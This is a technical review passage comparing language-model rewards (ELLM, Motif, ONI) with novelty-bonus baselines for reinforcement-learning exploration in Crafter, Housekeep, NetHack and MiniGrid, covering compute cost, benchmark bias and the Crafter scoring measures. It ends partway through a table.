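RND had a mixed record when Küttler and colleagues tested it in the study that introduced NetHack as a research environment. It led to consistently worse results on a task about eating, but Klissarov and colleagues cite the same study as showing that RND improved performance on certain tasks. No agent, with or without the RND bonus, found the Oracle, except for one character in a single lucky episode.

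The results for NovelD were more favourable. *BeBold* reported that its method beat RND and IMPALA, a standard learning algorithm without a novelty bonus, on every NetHack task tested. The margin was especially large on the task of reaching a staircase with the character's pet. Klissarov and colleagues describe the later NovelD paper as showing little or no benefit on the score and Oracle tasks. These accounts are compatible if NovelD helped a lot with the pet task but only slightly with the score. They also suggest that a good novelty bonus helps most with finding staircases, which Motif's third- and fourth-level tasks require.

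Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu's 2023 study found that MiniHack results depended heavily on whether a novelty bonus was computed over all of training or only within the current episode. MiniHack's tasks are far smaller than the full game of NetHack, but this finding still means that one novelty bonus failing on a NetHack-like task is weak evidence about how others would perform.

Klissarov and colleagues also cite *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga et al., 2020) for the finding that most such methods don't work well outside the games they were designed for. This makes RND's failure on NetHack less surprising. But it also weakens RND as a baseline, since its success on Montezuma's Revenge is then a poor reason to expect it to do well in a very different game.

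The defence is convincing for the Oracle and score tasks, where several groups found little or no benefit from novelty bonuses. It is much weaker for the third and fourth dungeon levels, which none of these earlier results cover. The evidence against novelty bonuses on those levels comes from the Motif runs, including the unclear result in the appendix. Even if RND failed completely, that wouldn't show that these levels require a language model, because Zheng and colleagues' word-vector agent reached them without one.

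### Newer comparisons

Researchers still choose novelty baselines inconsistently. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to divide a task into stages and write code that detected when the agent completed each one, which earned the agent a reward. On MiniGrid tasks, the only novelty baseline was ICM, a 2017 method that rewards errors in predicting the next state. The ARM-FM agent did better than ICM at every map size tested on DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. On three harder tasks, it came close to the maximum reward while every baseline failed to make progress.

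*BeBold* had already reported in 2020 that novelty bonuses could solve versions of KeyCorridor, one of the harder tasks. Even RND with an episodic rule solved one version. The two studies don't contradict each other, because map size, the learning algorithm and the amount of training could all explain the difference. But ICM's failure doesn't show that novelty bonuses fail in general, especially since Creus Castanyer and colleagues used only three seeds.

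E3B and NovelD can still improve performance substantially on suitable tasks. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested them in a MiniGrid task where the agent must look at an object, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. With a narrow field of view and no bonus, three of their five networks with memory succeeded about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. E3B raised their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points and NovelD by 30 to 44, averaged over ten seeds.

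Neither E3B nor NovelD was always better. When the invisible-path task rewarded agents for progress, E3B did not help GatedDeltaNet, whose success rate went from 67% to 65%, while NovelD raised it to 82%. An experimenter who tried only E3B could easily have concluded that novelty bonuses were useless on that task.

Newer bonuses have mostly been compared with older ones. For example, the 2026 method CIG was compared with RND and E3B. SENSEI compared rewards from a vision-language model with novelty methods, but in MiniHack and on a simulated robot arm. There appears to be no published comparison of these newer novelty bonuses with ELLM in Crafter, or with Motif or ONI in the full game of NetHack.

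## What did the annotation and the earlier gameplay data cost?

The language-model methods used much more compute and gameplay data than their learning curves suggest. ONI ran a second machine throughout training, and Motif relied on earlier agents that had played NetHack for one to ten billion steps, depending on how one counts. Spending the same resources on longer baseline runs would probably not have closed the gap on the tasks where the baselines never succeeded. The information in Motif's earlier games may have mattered more than the compute used to produce them, because the agents that played them had been trained on the game score.

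### What a learning curve leaves out

A learning curve usually plots performance against environment steps, the number of actions the agent has taken. Counting steps makes sense for a robot, which acts slowly and wears out, but a fast simulator can run many steps in little time. In the ONI experiments, an agent without a language model took about 32,000 NetHack steps per second on one machine, so a million steps took about half a minute. Computing time is the scarcer resource here, and two agents can use very different amounts of it for the same number of steps.

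Before the first point on Motif's curve, other agents have already played the game and Llama 2 has compared the messages from their games. ONI and ELLM use a language model alongside the agent during training, which doesn't add to the step count. Novelty bonuses also take extra computation, since RND has to train its predictor, but they need no earlier games and no language model.

### Motif's earlier games and labels

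Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the NetHack score for a billion steps with each of 10 seeds, saving 100 episodes every 100 million steps. This produced about 10,000 episodes containing about 10 million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs for Llama 2 to compare.

Zheng and colleagues count the earlier gameplay as one billion extra steps, the length of a single run, but ten such runs take ten billion. The larger figure fits Motif better, because Klissarov and colleagues attribute some of the dataset's variety to differences between seeds, so they must have pooled games from several runs. However, they also needed score-trained agents as a baseline, and could have used the same runs for both. Anyone applying Motif to a new game would have to count these runs as extra unless they planned to run that baseline anyway.

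At the reported speed of about 20,000 steps per second on one V100 GPU, a billion steps take 14 hours and ten billion take 139 hours. Annotation adds to this, and Zheng and colleagues say it can take several days of GPU time.

Every Motif experiment used the same pairs, but each new prompt or language model needed its own annotations. There were eight sets, six from different prompts for the largest Llama 2 model and two from smaller versions, for a total of about 4 million labelled pairs. Any number of agents can use the same set. The standard set was used for 50 runs (five tasks with 10 seeds each), so even ten billion earlier gameplay steps come to only 200 million per run.

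### ONI's second machine

ONI needs no data from earlier games, but every training run uses a second machine only to serve the language model. With an A100 GPU in each machine, a run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours. In that time the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. At that rate, labelling all 2 billion observations would take more than five years.

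The agent also slows down a little, from 32,000 steps per second to 30,000 with the lookup table and 26,000 with the classifier, which has to be trained at the same time. Zheng and colleagues kept the slowdown this small by never pausing the game to wait for a label.

Some of the labelling time may be unnecessary. For each message, the prompt requires the language model to write down what it knows about NetHack and analyse the message before labelling it. The model therefore described the same game hundreds of thousands of times. A shorter prompt would reduce this time, though the labels might be worse.

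### ELLM's queries and its cache

In its basic form, ELLM queries the language model for goals at every step. Du and colleagues report 0.02 seconds per query, so the queries for a run of 5 million steps would take about 27 hours, and far longer after reaching OpenAI's rate limit. Training ran at roughly 100,000 steps an hour, or 50 hours for the same run, so the queries would increase the run time by more than half.

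They estimate that such a run would also cost thousands of dollars. Codex, the model they used in Crafter, was free, but the Housekeep model cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments). At 100 tokens per query, 5 million queries would cost $10,000.

Du and colleagues avoided most of this cost by storing the answers and sharing them between runs. By the end of their experiments, a new run made almost no queries.

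The cache works so well because the queries repeat. Crafter's captions name each kind of object only once, and each Housekeep query covers one object and one place. This repetition is another benefit of captions from the simulator, because a captioner that described the same scene in different words each time would make many of the stored answers useless. ELLM's test with a trained captioner avoided this problem by keeping the hard-coded descriptions of the agent's situation.

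### What the baselines could do with the same budget

To compare the methods fairly, one can convert each method's full cost into steps for an agent without a language model:

$$N_{\text{eq}} = N_{\text{pre}} + v\,(H_{\text{train}} + H_{\text{LM}})$$

Here $N_{\text{pre}}$ is the number of steps in earlier games, $H_{\text{train}}$ is the GPU hours for the main run, $H_{\text{LM}}$ is the GPU hours for the language model, and $v$ is the number of steps the plain agent takes per hour. For ONI, $N_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, both machines run for about 19.5 hours, and $v$ is about 115 million. The plain agent could therefore take about 4.5 billion steps, compared with ONI's 2 billion.

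For Motif, the table assumes a main run of 2 billion steps, as in the ONI experiments, and four GPU-days of annotation at 20,000 steps per second. The four days are a guess at what "several days" means. The table also treats different GPUs as equal and leaves out the compute used to train the reward network.

| Method | Steps on the learning curve | Steps for a plain agent at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
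| ONI | 2 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Motif, counting one earlier run | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Motif, counting ten earlier runs | 2 billion | 19 billion |
| Motif, ten earlier runs shared by 50 agents | 2 billion | 2.3 billion |
| ELLM in its original setup, without a cache | 5 million | 7.8 million |

An RND agent would get somewhat fewer steps than the table shows, because it also has to train its predictor.

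Motif's computing time per agent depends mostly on how many agents share the same annotations and earlier gameplay data. The first agent takes a lot of computing time, but each additional one takes little. ONI's second machine must run again for every agent unless the labels are saved and reused. By the table's figures, Motif uses less total computing time than ONI after about seven agents, even counting all ten earlier runs. ONI therefore doesn't save computing time in a large study, and its main advantage over Motif is that it doesn't need earlier games.

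The extra steps would probably have done little for the baseline trained only on the extrinsic reward in the three sparse NetHack tasks. It never succeeded, so it had no reward to learn from, and doubling its steps would do little more than double its chances of a lucky success. The effect on RND is harder to predict. Its bonus encourages the agent to keep exploring, but the bonus shrinks as the predictor learns, so doubling the length of a run doesn't double the total bonus.

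Longer training is more likely to help on the score task, where rewards are frequent. But there is some evidence that the choice of method still matters in NetHack even with much longer training. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion steps, 15 times as many as ONI. Agents with a controller that switched between several policies, each with its own reward, did significantly better than ordinary agents with a single policy. The study didn't compare language-model rewards with novelty bonuses.

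The extra computing time might have been more useful for running the missing baselines. ONI's main experiments took 60 runs (three versions, four tasks and five seeds), each with a machine for the language model. Running RND, E3B and NovelD on the same tasks with the same number of seeds would also have taken 60 runs. At the plain agent's speed, 2 billion steps take about 17 hours, which is less time than each language-model machine was in use. Those machines could therefore have run roughly all the missing novelty baselines, though without any tuning.

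### How few annotations are enough

Zheng and colleagues suggest that many of ONI's annotations are redundant. They compared language-model servers with one and four V100 GPUs on the score and Oracle tasks. Using four GPUs roughly doubled the number of annotations but made no significant difference to performance.

In the test with fewer labels, using a random 10% caused no sharp drop in performance, and 1% was still enough for the classifier, though not for the lookup table. If the language model produced its usual 810,000 labels, 1% is about 8,100. At ONI's normal speed, producing that many takes about 12 minutes of GPU time, compared with the 19 to 20 hours that the second machine ran. Discarding labels saved no time in the experiment, since the language model had already produced them. But if a slower server gives the same result, annotation needs almost no GPU time, and the plain agent's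 equal budget falls from 4.5 billion steps to about 2.2 billion.

The labels would still have to arrive at the right time. A message for reaching a new dungeon level can't be labelled until an agent gets there, so a language model that ran only for the first 12 minutes would not label it. A small server that runs throughout training, or one that several agents share, would be more practical.

Motif also seems to use more annotations than it needs. Klissarov and colleagues got only slightly worse results with some subsets of around 100,000 pairs, a fifth of the full set. ELLM-BoW, the word-vector method, used no language-model annotations and did about as well as Motif and ONI on the main tasks.

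This weakens the objection that the language-model methods did better because they used more resources. It also makes the step-based comparisons look fairer than the total resource use suggests, at least for ONI.

### What Motif's dataset gave away

Motif's earlier games are harder to dismiss as a source of information. Reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels is supposed to be hard because the agent gets no reward until it arrives. But the agents that supplied Motif's messages received the game score, which rewards progress much more often. Zheng and colleagues therefore call Motif "inapplicable" in a truly reward-free setting. Without such a reward, a researcher may be unable to produce varied games to label.

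The dataset could help in at least two ways. It includes messages from parts of the game that a beginner seldom reaches, so Motif's reward network can learn to score them before its own agent has ever seen them. It also determines which messages count as good. Before training the agent, Klissarov and colleagues rescaled each message's score using the dataset's mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$:

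$$\tilde r(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m) - \mu_D}{\sigma_D}$$

Motif then set the reward to zero for every message below the dataset's median. A message about finding a few gold pieces might be above the median in a dataset of beginners' games but below it in one of experts' games. Motif's agents therefore started with a scale based on other agents' play, while ONI's ranking version had to build its scale as it went along.

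Motif's experiments on the sparse tasks also lack an obvious baseline, an agent trained on the score for a billion steps and then switched to the new task. The earlier training could matter a great deal, because score-trained agents rush down the stairs and the dungeon-level tasks require descending. Such an agent might reach the third level often enough to start learning from the task's reward. Klissarov and colleagues considered an agent that imitates the games in the dataset, but left it out because such agents typically never do better than the ones they copy. That is a good reason to omit it from the score task, but on tasks where every other baseline had a success rate of zero, matching the earlier agents might have been an improvement.

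Several points count against this criticism. The dataset contains no actions or rewards, so Motif's agent can't copy the earlier agents' moves, and Llama 2 isn't told which messages came from high-scoring games. Motif's agent also performed much better than the agents that produced the data, sometimes twice as well, so it must have done more than reproduce their play. Klissarov and colleagues add that observations are often easier to collect than rewards, for instance from videos of people playing. Such videos would make Motif usable without a score, but they would supply even more knowledge about where to go in the game.

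They also tested how much data quality mattered by removing pairs according to the scores of the episodes they came from. In one test, they discarded every pair with an observation from an episode that scored above a maximum, which they lowered in stages from 1,300 to 400. In the other, they cut equal shares from the top and bottom of the score distribution, from 5% to 35% at each end, which left less variety. Each time, they trained a new reward network and then an agent with both rewards.

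Lowering the maximum score allowed in the data to 700, or removing up to 25% of the data from each end, reduced performance only slightly. Performance collapsed at the most extreme setting in each test, where only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained. Motif therefore doesn't need games by especially good agents.

But the tests changed the number of pairs as well as their quality. The second test keeps a pair only if it keeps both observations, so cutting 35% at each end leaves about $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the pairs. The collapse could be due to the loss of variety or to having about 45,000 pairs instead of 500,000. A random sample of the same size would have separated these explanations. Even the low-scoring games came from agents that were learning to raise the score, so the tests don't show whether Motif would work with games played at random.

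The best evidence comes from ONI, which has no such dataset and still matches Motif on every main task except the Oracle. On the other tasks, an agent evidently doesn't need data from score-trained agents to do about as well as Motif. The earlier games may have helped Motif with the Oracle, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

### How newer papers report the cost

Newer papers often give some figure for cost, but in units that are hard to compare. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* is unusually helpful because it lists training speed next to performance. The table shows its results in Craftax-Classic after 5 million steps, with training time calculated from the speed. SGRL is the paper's own method, AdaRefiner is another method in which a language model suggests goals, and PPO is a standard learning algorithm that uses only the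 game's own reward. The score is Crafter's overall score.

| Method | Score | Steps per second | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.8% | 13,530 | 6 minutes |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 90 | 15 hours |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 30 | 46 hours |
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 | 45 minutes |

PPO could have run for about 750 million steps in the time ELLM took. ELLM led PPO by only 3.6 points, with standard deviations of 2.5 for ELLM and 5.7 for PPO. PPO could easily come out ahead in a comparison at equal time, although it might level off long before 750 million steps.

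ELLM was this slow even though it received new goals only every 200 steps, a limit set to save time and money. The result is therefore for a limited version of ELLM, which may have performed worse than one with more frequent suggestions. SGRL is much faster because its language model writes a program that chooses the goals, then updates their priorities only every 2 million steps. Even so, PPO could have taken about 37 million steps in the time SGRL needed for 5 million.

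Other papers give the cost in money. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), in which language models play text games directly, reports $4 to $6 for a run of 1,000 steps. This is cheap for a short game, but at the same price per step, a run as long as ONI's would cost $8 million to $12 million, which is a good reason to use a language model to train a small, fast agent instead of having the language model choose every action.

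A method can also depend on resources spent in earlier papers. *MaestroMotif* (2024) trains agents in several separate skills and needs a new set of annotations for each. Its pairs of observations come from games played by a Motif agent, whose reward depended on earlier games. If score-trained agents played those earlier games, as in the original Motif experiments, MaestroMotif indirectly relies on the resources used to produce them and the information they contain, even if its own training never uses the score.

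## How does the choice of Crafter, Housekeep or NetHack affect the result?

All three benchmarks suit an agent with human common sense, so results on them probably overstate how much a language model would help in an arbitrary environment. Du and colleagues modified Crafter for the ELLM experiments in a way that made common sense more useful, and Housekeep's correct answers are common-sense judgments. NetHack is much older than Motif and has been written about extensively online, and the Motif and ONI tasks cover mainly its opening levels. In a newer study of small grid puzzles, rewards written by a language model helped greatly on some tasks and lowered success on others.

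### Crafter with 260 actions

Crafter's original "do" action attacks when the agent faces a zombie and eats when the agent faces a plant. Du and colleagues argue that this action contains a great deal of human knowledge, because attacking and eating would require very different movements in a real environment. They instead use separate verb-and-noun actions, which raise the number of actions from 17 to 260 and include pairs such as "eat zombie" that achieve nothing. They did this partly to give a language model the chance to narrow the possible goals down to reasonable ones.

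The change makes useful events much rarer in random play. An agent that faces a tree and picks an action at random has a 1 in 17 chance of chopping it in the original game and a 1 in 260 chance in the modified one. Suppose it has to pick the right action at two particular moments, first to chop a tree and later to place a table. The chances of getting both right are

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{17}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{289} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{260}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{67{,}600}$$

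The 260 actions probably include many duplicates. Du and colleagues list 19 nouns and 13 verbs, but six of the verbs, such as "sleep" and "move left", take no noun, so there are only 139 different actions. Since 260 is 13 times 20, the game probably combines every verb with each of the 19 nouns and with no noun, so that "move left" appears 20 times. If so, a random agent still walks around about as often as before, and only the useful interactions have become rarer.

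A language model can rule out a Crafter goal such as "eat zombie" without trying it. Crafter's vocabulary allows 133 pairings of a noun with a verb that takes an object, while Codex suggested 51 different goals, 15 of which were good. RND and the Novelty control have no such filter.

The Novelty control might have done much better with Crafter's original 17 actions. An agent can't try to drink a tree in that version, so nearly every event Novelty could reward would be sensible. Novelty would then be almost the same as Oracle, the agent with a correct list of goals, which reached 9 achievements to ELLM's 6. A simple rule that rewards each kind of event once per episode might therefore match or beat ELLM in the original game, but Du and colleagues don't report this test. RND might still do badly, since its bonus isn't tied to particular events.

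Real environments offer many pointless actions, and Du and colleagues note that ruling them out by hand is unlikely to scale. The larger action set in the modified Crafter is a reasonable model of that problem. But the experimenters chose how many pointless actions to include, and the size of ELLM's lead probably depends on that choice.

Du and colleagues also made the game easier to help every method learn. The agent does more damage to enemies, and a table requires one piece of wood instead of two. When they trained agents without these simplifications, using three seeds, most results changed only slightly and the ranking of the methods stayed the same, so they don't explain ELLM's lead.

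The paper doesn't state whether this test also restored the original 17 actions. The test probably didn't, because the paper describes the larger set as making exploration harder, so it is unlikely to count that set as a simplification. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the lead depends on the 260 actions.

### Comparing ELLM with other Crafter agents

These changes make it risky to compare ELLM's results with those of other Crafter agents. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of DLLM, the follow-up to ELLM that uses a world model. The table shows some of their results. Rainbow is related to the learning algorithm ELLM uses, ResNet is a type of image network, and Achievement Distillation is designed to discover how achievements depend on one another. The reward in Crafter is about 1 for each new achievement, so the total reward is close to the number of achievements.

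| Agent | Training steps | Total reward | Crafter's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | 5 million | 6.0 | Not given |
| Achievement Distillation | 1 million | 12.6 | 21.8% |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 11.7 | 14.5% |
| PPO with ResNet | 1 million | 10.3 | 15.6% |
| Rainbow | 1 million | 5.0 | 4.3% |
| PPO | 1 million | 4.2 | 4.6% |
| Random play | None | 2.1 | 1.6% |

ELLM earned about half as much as DreamerV3 with five times as much training, but the agents may have played different versions of the game. Liu and colleagues used ELLM's official code and don't mention which set of actions it had. Their figure of 6.0 is very close to the 6 achievements that ELLM reached in the modified game, which suggests that this row also comes from the modified game. If so, ELLM had to choose among 260 actions while the other agents could use "do", though ELLM also faced weaker enemies and needed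 fewer materials to make a table.

The agents may also have had different rewards. In the original ELLM experiments, agents explored Crafter without extrinsic reward, whereas PPO and DreamerV3 normally train with it. The image network may matter as much as these other differences, since PPO's reward was 4.2 in one row and 10.3 in the row with ResNet.

The order of ELLM and PPO changes between papers. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* reports that ELLM finished slightly ahead of PPO on Craftax-Classic after the same number of steps. In the table above, PPO with ResNet is far ahead of ELLM after a fifth as many steps. Neither result reliably shows how ELLM ranks among Crafter agents. The original comparison with RND, APT and Novelty is sounder because all the agents played the same modified game.

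### Housekeep and its crowdsourced answers

Housekeep defines correct placements by crowdsourcing people's opinions on where household objects belong. ELLM put essentially the same question to text-davinci-002, a language model trained on human writing. The benchmark and the model therefore draw on the same body of opinion, so the model's answers are close to the correct placements from the start.

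Du and colleagues write that they intentionally chose a domain in which exploring reasonable goals during pretraining would strongly benefit the later task. They also found that ELLM agents lost little when training switched from the language model's placements to the correct ones, which they explain by noting that the two tasks were very similar. RND and APT agents faced a bigger change at the switch.

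The original Housekeep benchmark has a large set of household scenes. Du and colleagues used its first four tasks, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The table shows how often the language model accepted correct placements and rejected incorrect ones.

| Task | Misplaced objects | Correct placements accepted | Incorrect placements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
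| 2 | Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Pack of Pepsi cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

ELLM's much higher success rates on the first two tasks fit these figures, but the percentages for correct placements appear to come from very small numbers. The simplest fractions that match them are 6 out of 7 for the first task and 7 out of 8 for the second. With so few, one different answer would change the model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points.

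The model's approvals are also less reliable than the third column suggests, because incorrect placements are far more common than correct ones. Suppose the second task has 8 correct placements and 80 incorrect ones. At the accuracies in the table, the model would approve 7 of the correct placements and about 8 of the incorrect ones, so about 47% of the approved placements would be correct. This is still a big improvement on rewarding every placement, since only 9% of all placements are correct.

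Some of the model's mistakes are also debatable. It accepted putting the vase on the living room table and rejected putting the pan in the living room cabinet. Both answers are wrong by the benchmark's labels, but Du and colleagues consider them reasonable and suggest that people disagree about such cases.

Housekeep is a fair test for a household robot, because owners usually want things where people expect to find them. It is a weaker test of exploration, which normally involves finding out what an environment rewards. In a warehouse that stores goods by delivery date, a language model's predictions about where vases belong would not help, but a novelty bonus would work as well as it does elsewhere.

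### NetHack and its guides

NetHack players have written detailed guides and wikis since the game appeared in 1987, and Llama 2 probably saw some of this material in training. Klissarov and colleagues chose the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for Motif partly because their checks showed that it had enough common sense and knew enough about NetHack to judge the game's messages.

FLAN-T5, the older model that described NetHack as a first-person shooter, could have been a useful control. Training an agent on its preferences would have shown how much general common sense helps without knowledge of the game. But all of Motif's annotations came from versions of Llama 2. Comparing those versions doesn't isolate that effect either, because a larger model may know more about NetHack, know more about the world in general, or reason better.

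Specialist knowledge may not matter much on these tasks, since NetHack's messages use ordinary English words for doors, gold, stairs and killing. ELLM-BoW succeeded without using any model that had read a guide to NetHack, which supports this.

The choice of tasks probably contributes to this. NetHack's full dungeon has about 50 levels, but all the tasks except the game score involve only the upper ones. Everyday intuitions usually work there, because weak monsters are worth killing and doors lead to new rooms.

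Other parts of the game have rules that common sense doesn't predict. For example, picking up a dead cockatrice with bare hands turns the player to stone. A language model might have learned this from game guides. It could therefore be more valuable later in the game if it reproduces such rules correctly, or less valuable if it rewards fatal mistakes. The Motif and ONI tasks can't show which, because their agents seldom get that far.

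### How familiar the game is to the model

Liu and colleagues measured the quality of GPT-4's goals in Minecraft, Crafter and HomeGrid, which differ in how much people have written about them. They had the Minecraft goals labelled by hand and checked the Crafter goals with scripts. HomeGrid is the small simulated house from their other experiments, used here in its standard setting.

| Share of goals | Minecraft | Crafter | HomeGrid |
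|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in any situation | 0.5% | 10.8% | 3.5% |
| Unsuited to the agent's current situation | 7.7% | 38.8% | 24.3% |

GPT-4 did best in Minecraft, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its training data contains a lot of information about that game. The prompts and labelling methods differed, so the exact size of the performance gaps means little, but the better result in Minecraft is consistent with the idea that familiarity with a game helps.

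Crafter may be an awkward case because it resembles Minecraft but doesn't allow everything Minecraft does. In the ELLM experiments, Codex sometimes suggested building a house, which is possible in Minecraft but not in Crafter. Such impossible goals made up 5.0% of its suggestions with the standard prompt and 24.5% with a prompt that told it to use its knowledge of Minecraft. That prompt also had fewer examples, so the reference to Minecraft may not be the only cause of the increase.

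However, better goals didn't lead to a larger gain. DLLM beat the strongest baseline by 9.9% in Minecraft, compared with 21.1% in Crafter and 27.7% in HomeGrid. These percentages come from different measures, and the baselines differ in strength. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 already reached 9.1 of the 12 milestones without a language model, which left little room to improve. A language-model reward therefore shows the largest gain on benchmarks where the model suggests good goals and other agents still do badly.

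ELLM did poorly outside its original benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that it failed in HomeGrid and reached only 0.3 milestones in Minecraft, where PPO reached 4.1. They obtained ELLM's goals in the same way as DLLM's, so poor suggestions are unlikely to be the main reason. They suggest that Minecraft may have been too complex for ELLM and that its agent struggled to understand the task descriptions in HomeGrid. Good suggestions help only if the agent can learn to carry them out, and Crafter makes this easier because an action's name often matches the goal exactly.

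### Opposite results within one set of puzzles

Games differ in many ways at once, so comparing similar tasks gives a clearer view. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested nine MiniGrid tasks in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Unlike in Motif and ELLM, the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the reward as a program, which can read the agent's position, what the agent is carrying, and a short description of the latest event. In one version the model writes the program once, and in the other it revises the program up to three times after short training runs.

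The table shows success rates for five of the tasks, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | What the agent must do | No added reward | Program written once | Program revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | Find a key and get into a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | Fetch a key, open a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
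| LavaGap | Get past lava to a goal | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The added reward helped most when a task had several steps with obvious names and the agent rarely succeeded without help. A language model can use the fact that keys open doors to write a reward for picking up the key. LavaGap and FourRooms mainly require the agent to find a way through, so they have few intermediate events to reward. The agent succeeded less often on both with the added reward, although the drop with the revised program could be due to chance.

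A study would have reported a large gain if it had tested only DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but a loss if it had tested only LavaGap and FourRooms. Crafter and NetHack are closer to the first pair because they involve tools, doors and other recognisable steps. They can still be fair tests, but their results may not apply to tasks that consist mainly of finding a route.

Map size can matter too, even for a novelty bonus. With the lowest of three weights tested, RND solved DoorKey every time on a 5×5 map but only 0.9% of the time on an 8×8 map. It didn't solve the larger map with the other two weights either. The choice of map size alone could therefore make RND look perfect or almost useless.

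Wang and colleagues found no reliable gain on two simulated running and hopping tasks, which already have frequent rewards. Du and colleagues expect ELLM to help less when common sense is irrelevant or hard to express in language, as in fine manipulation.

### Removing the meaning from names

A more direct test would keep the game the same but remove the meaning from its names. Du and colleagues cite *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) for a similar result with people, who become much worse at exploring a game when its objects give no clues to their meaning.

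A language model should lose its advantage in the same way. Suppose an experimenter replaced every noun and verb in Crafter's captions with an invented word, so that "chop tree" always became "dax blicket". The captions would still identify events perfectly, and the repeat penalty would still work, but the model could no longer tell which goals were sensible. Let $G_{\text{real}}$ be the agent's lead over one with an empty judgment when the words are real, and $G_{\text{invented}}$ its lead when they are invented. The difference

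$$G_{\text{real}} - G_{\text{invented}}$$

would estimate how much of the gain depends on the meaning of the words. The agents should not receive the captions as input in this test, because real words might also help them learn.

Changing an environment's rules would be a harsher test than changing its words. In Housekeep, an experimenter could shuffle the correct placements so that the vase belonged in the sink and the pan on the bed. The language model would then confidently suggest wrong placements, and an agent that followed its suggestions might do worse than one with a novelty bonus.

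The ELLM experiments included neither test, and the Motif and ONI experiments don't appear to have included them either. When Mu and colleagues replaced MiniHack's messages with arbitrary numbers, their novelty bonuses still worked fairly well. But those bonuses never depended on a language model's judgment, so the result doesn't show how well Motif would work after the same change.

Wang and colleagues ran a five-seed test that looks similar but left most of the meaningful information available. They removed the short event descriptions from both the prompt and the reward program's inputs. Success fell by only 2.2 percentage points on DoorKey but rose from 55.2% to 86.8% on KeyCorridor. The model could still use a field called "carrying", which is enough to recognise that the agent has picked up a key. The rise on KeyCorridor may also be mostly noise, because the version with event descriptions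 scored 86.7% in the main experiment.

Their study includes a small example of symbols with no obvious meaning. MiniGrid identifies actions by number, and with a basic prompt the model sometimes matched the numbers to the wrong actions. A fuller prompt explained every action and every part of the observation, and none of the resulting programs used an invalid action number. Programs written once with this prompt succeeded 79.2% of the time on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, up from 58.3% and 31.2%. The fuller prompt also warned against common mistakes, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement. A language model may still be able to help in an unfamiliar environment if someone explains the rules, but some of the useful knowledge would then come from that person.

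## Do the success measures favour milestones that have names?

The success measures favour named milestones to some extent. ELLM's main result in Crafter is a count of achievements, all of which a language model can name in a few words. Covering more of the map, or finding a useful strategy that has no name, adds nothing to the count. This bias can't explain why ELLM beat the Novelty control, which earned rewards for the same kinds of named event. But it does mean the result shows only that ELLM agents did more of the things people consider meaningful, not that they explored better in general. NetHack has a different problem, which is that Motif's agent usually passed the test for finding the Oracle without leaving the first dungeon level.

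### Two ways to score Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter and its 22 achievements. An agent can unlock some of them in any order, such as drinking water and eating a cow. Others depend on earlier steps. An agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, stone to build a furnace, a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, and an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond.

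Let $s_i$ be the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$ at least once. The measure that Du and colleagues used for ELLM, the mean number of distinct achievements per episode, is the sum of these rates:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{22} \frac{s_i}{100}$$

Hafner proposed a different summary, the Crafter score. It is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero:

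$$S = \sqrt[22]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})} - 1$$

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a game has four achievements. One agent unlocks two of them in every episode and never unlocks the others, so its success rates are 100, 100, 0 and 0 percent. Its mean is 2 achievements per episode, and its score is $\sqrt{101} - 1$, or about 9. A second agent unlocks each of the four in a quarter of its episodes, so its mean is 1 but its score is 25.

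Hafner intended this preference for breadth. In his example, collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none is real progress, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. A geometric mean averages logarithms, so the diamond gain counts about 13 times as much as the wood gain, whereas in the mean number of achievements it counts only a fifth as much.

The preference depends on an arbitrary choice of units. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) specifies that the rates run from 0 to 100. If they ran from 0 to 1, the agent with two reliable achievements would score 0.41 and the other agent 0.25, so the order would reverse again.

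Real results show similar disagreements. The table uses total reward instead of the mean number of achievements. The two are close, but the reward also changes by 0.1 for each health point the agent loses or regains. The first two pairs come from Hafner and the last two from Liu and colleagues.

| Agent with the higher Crafter score | Agent with the higher total reward |
|---|---|
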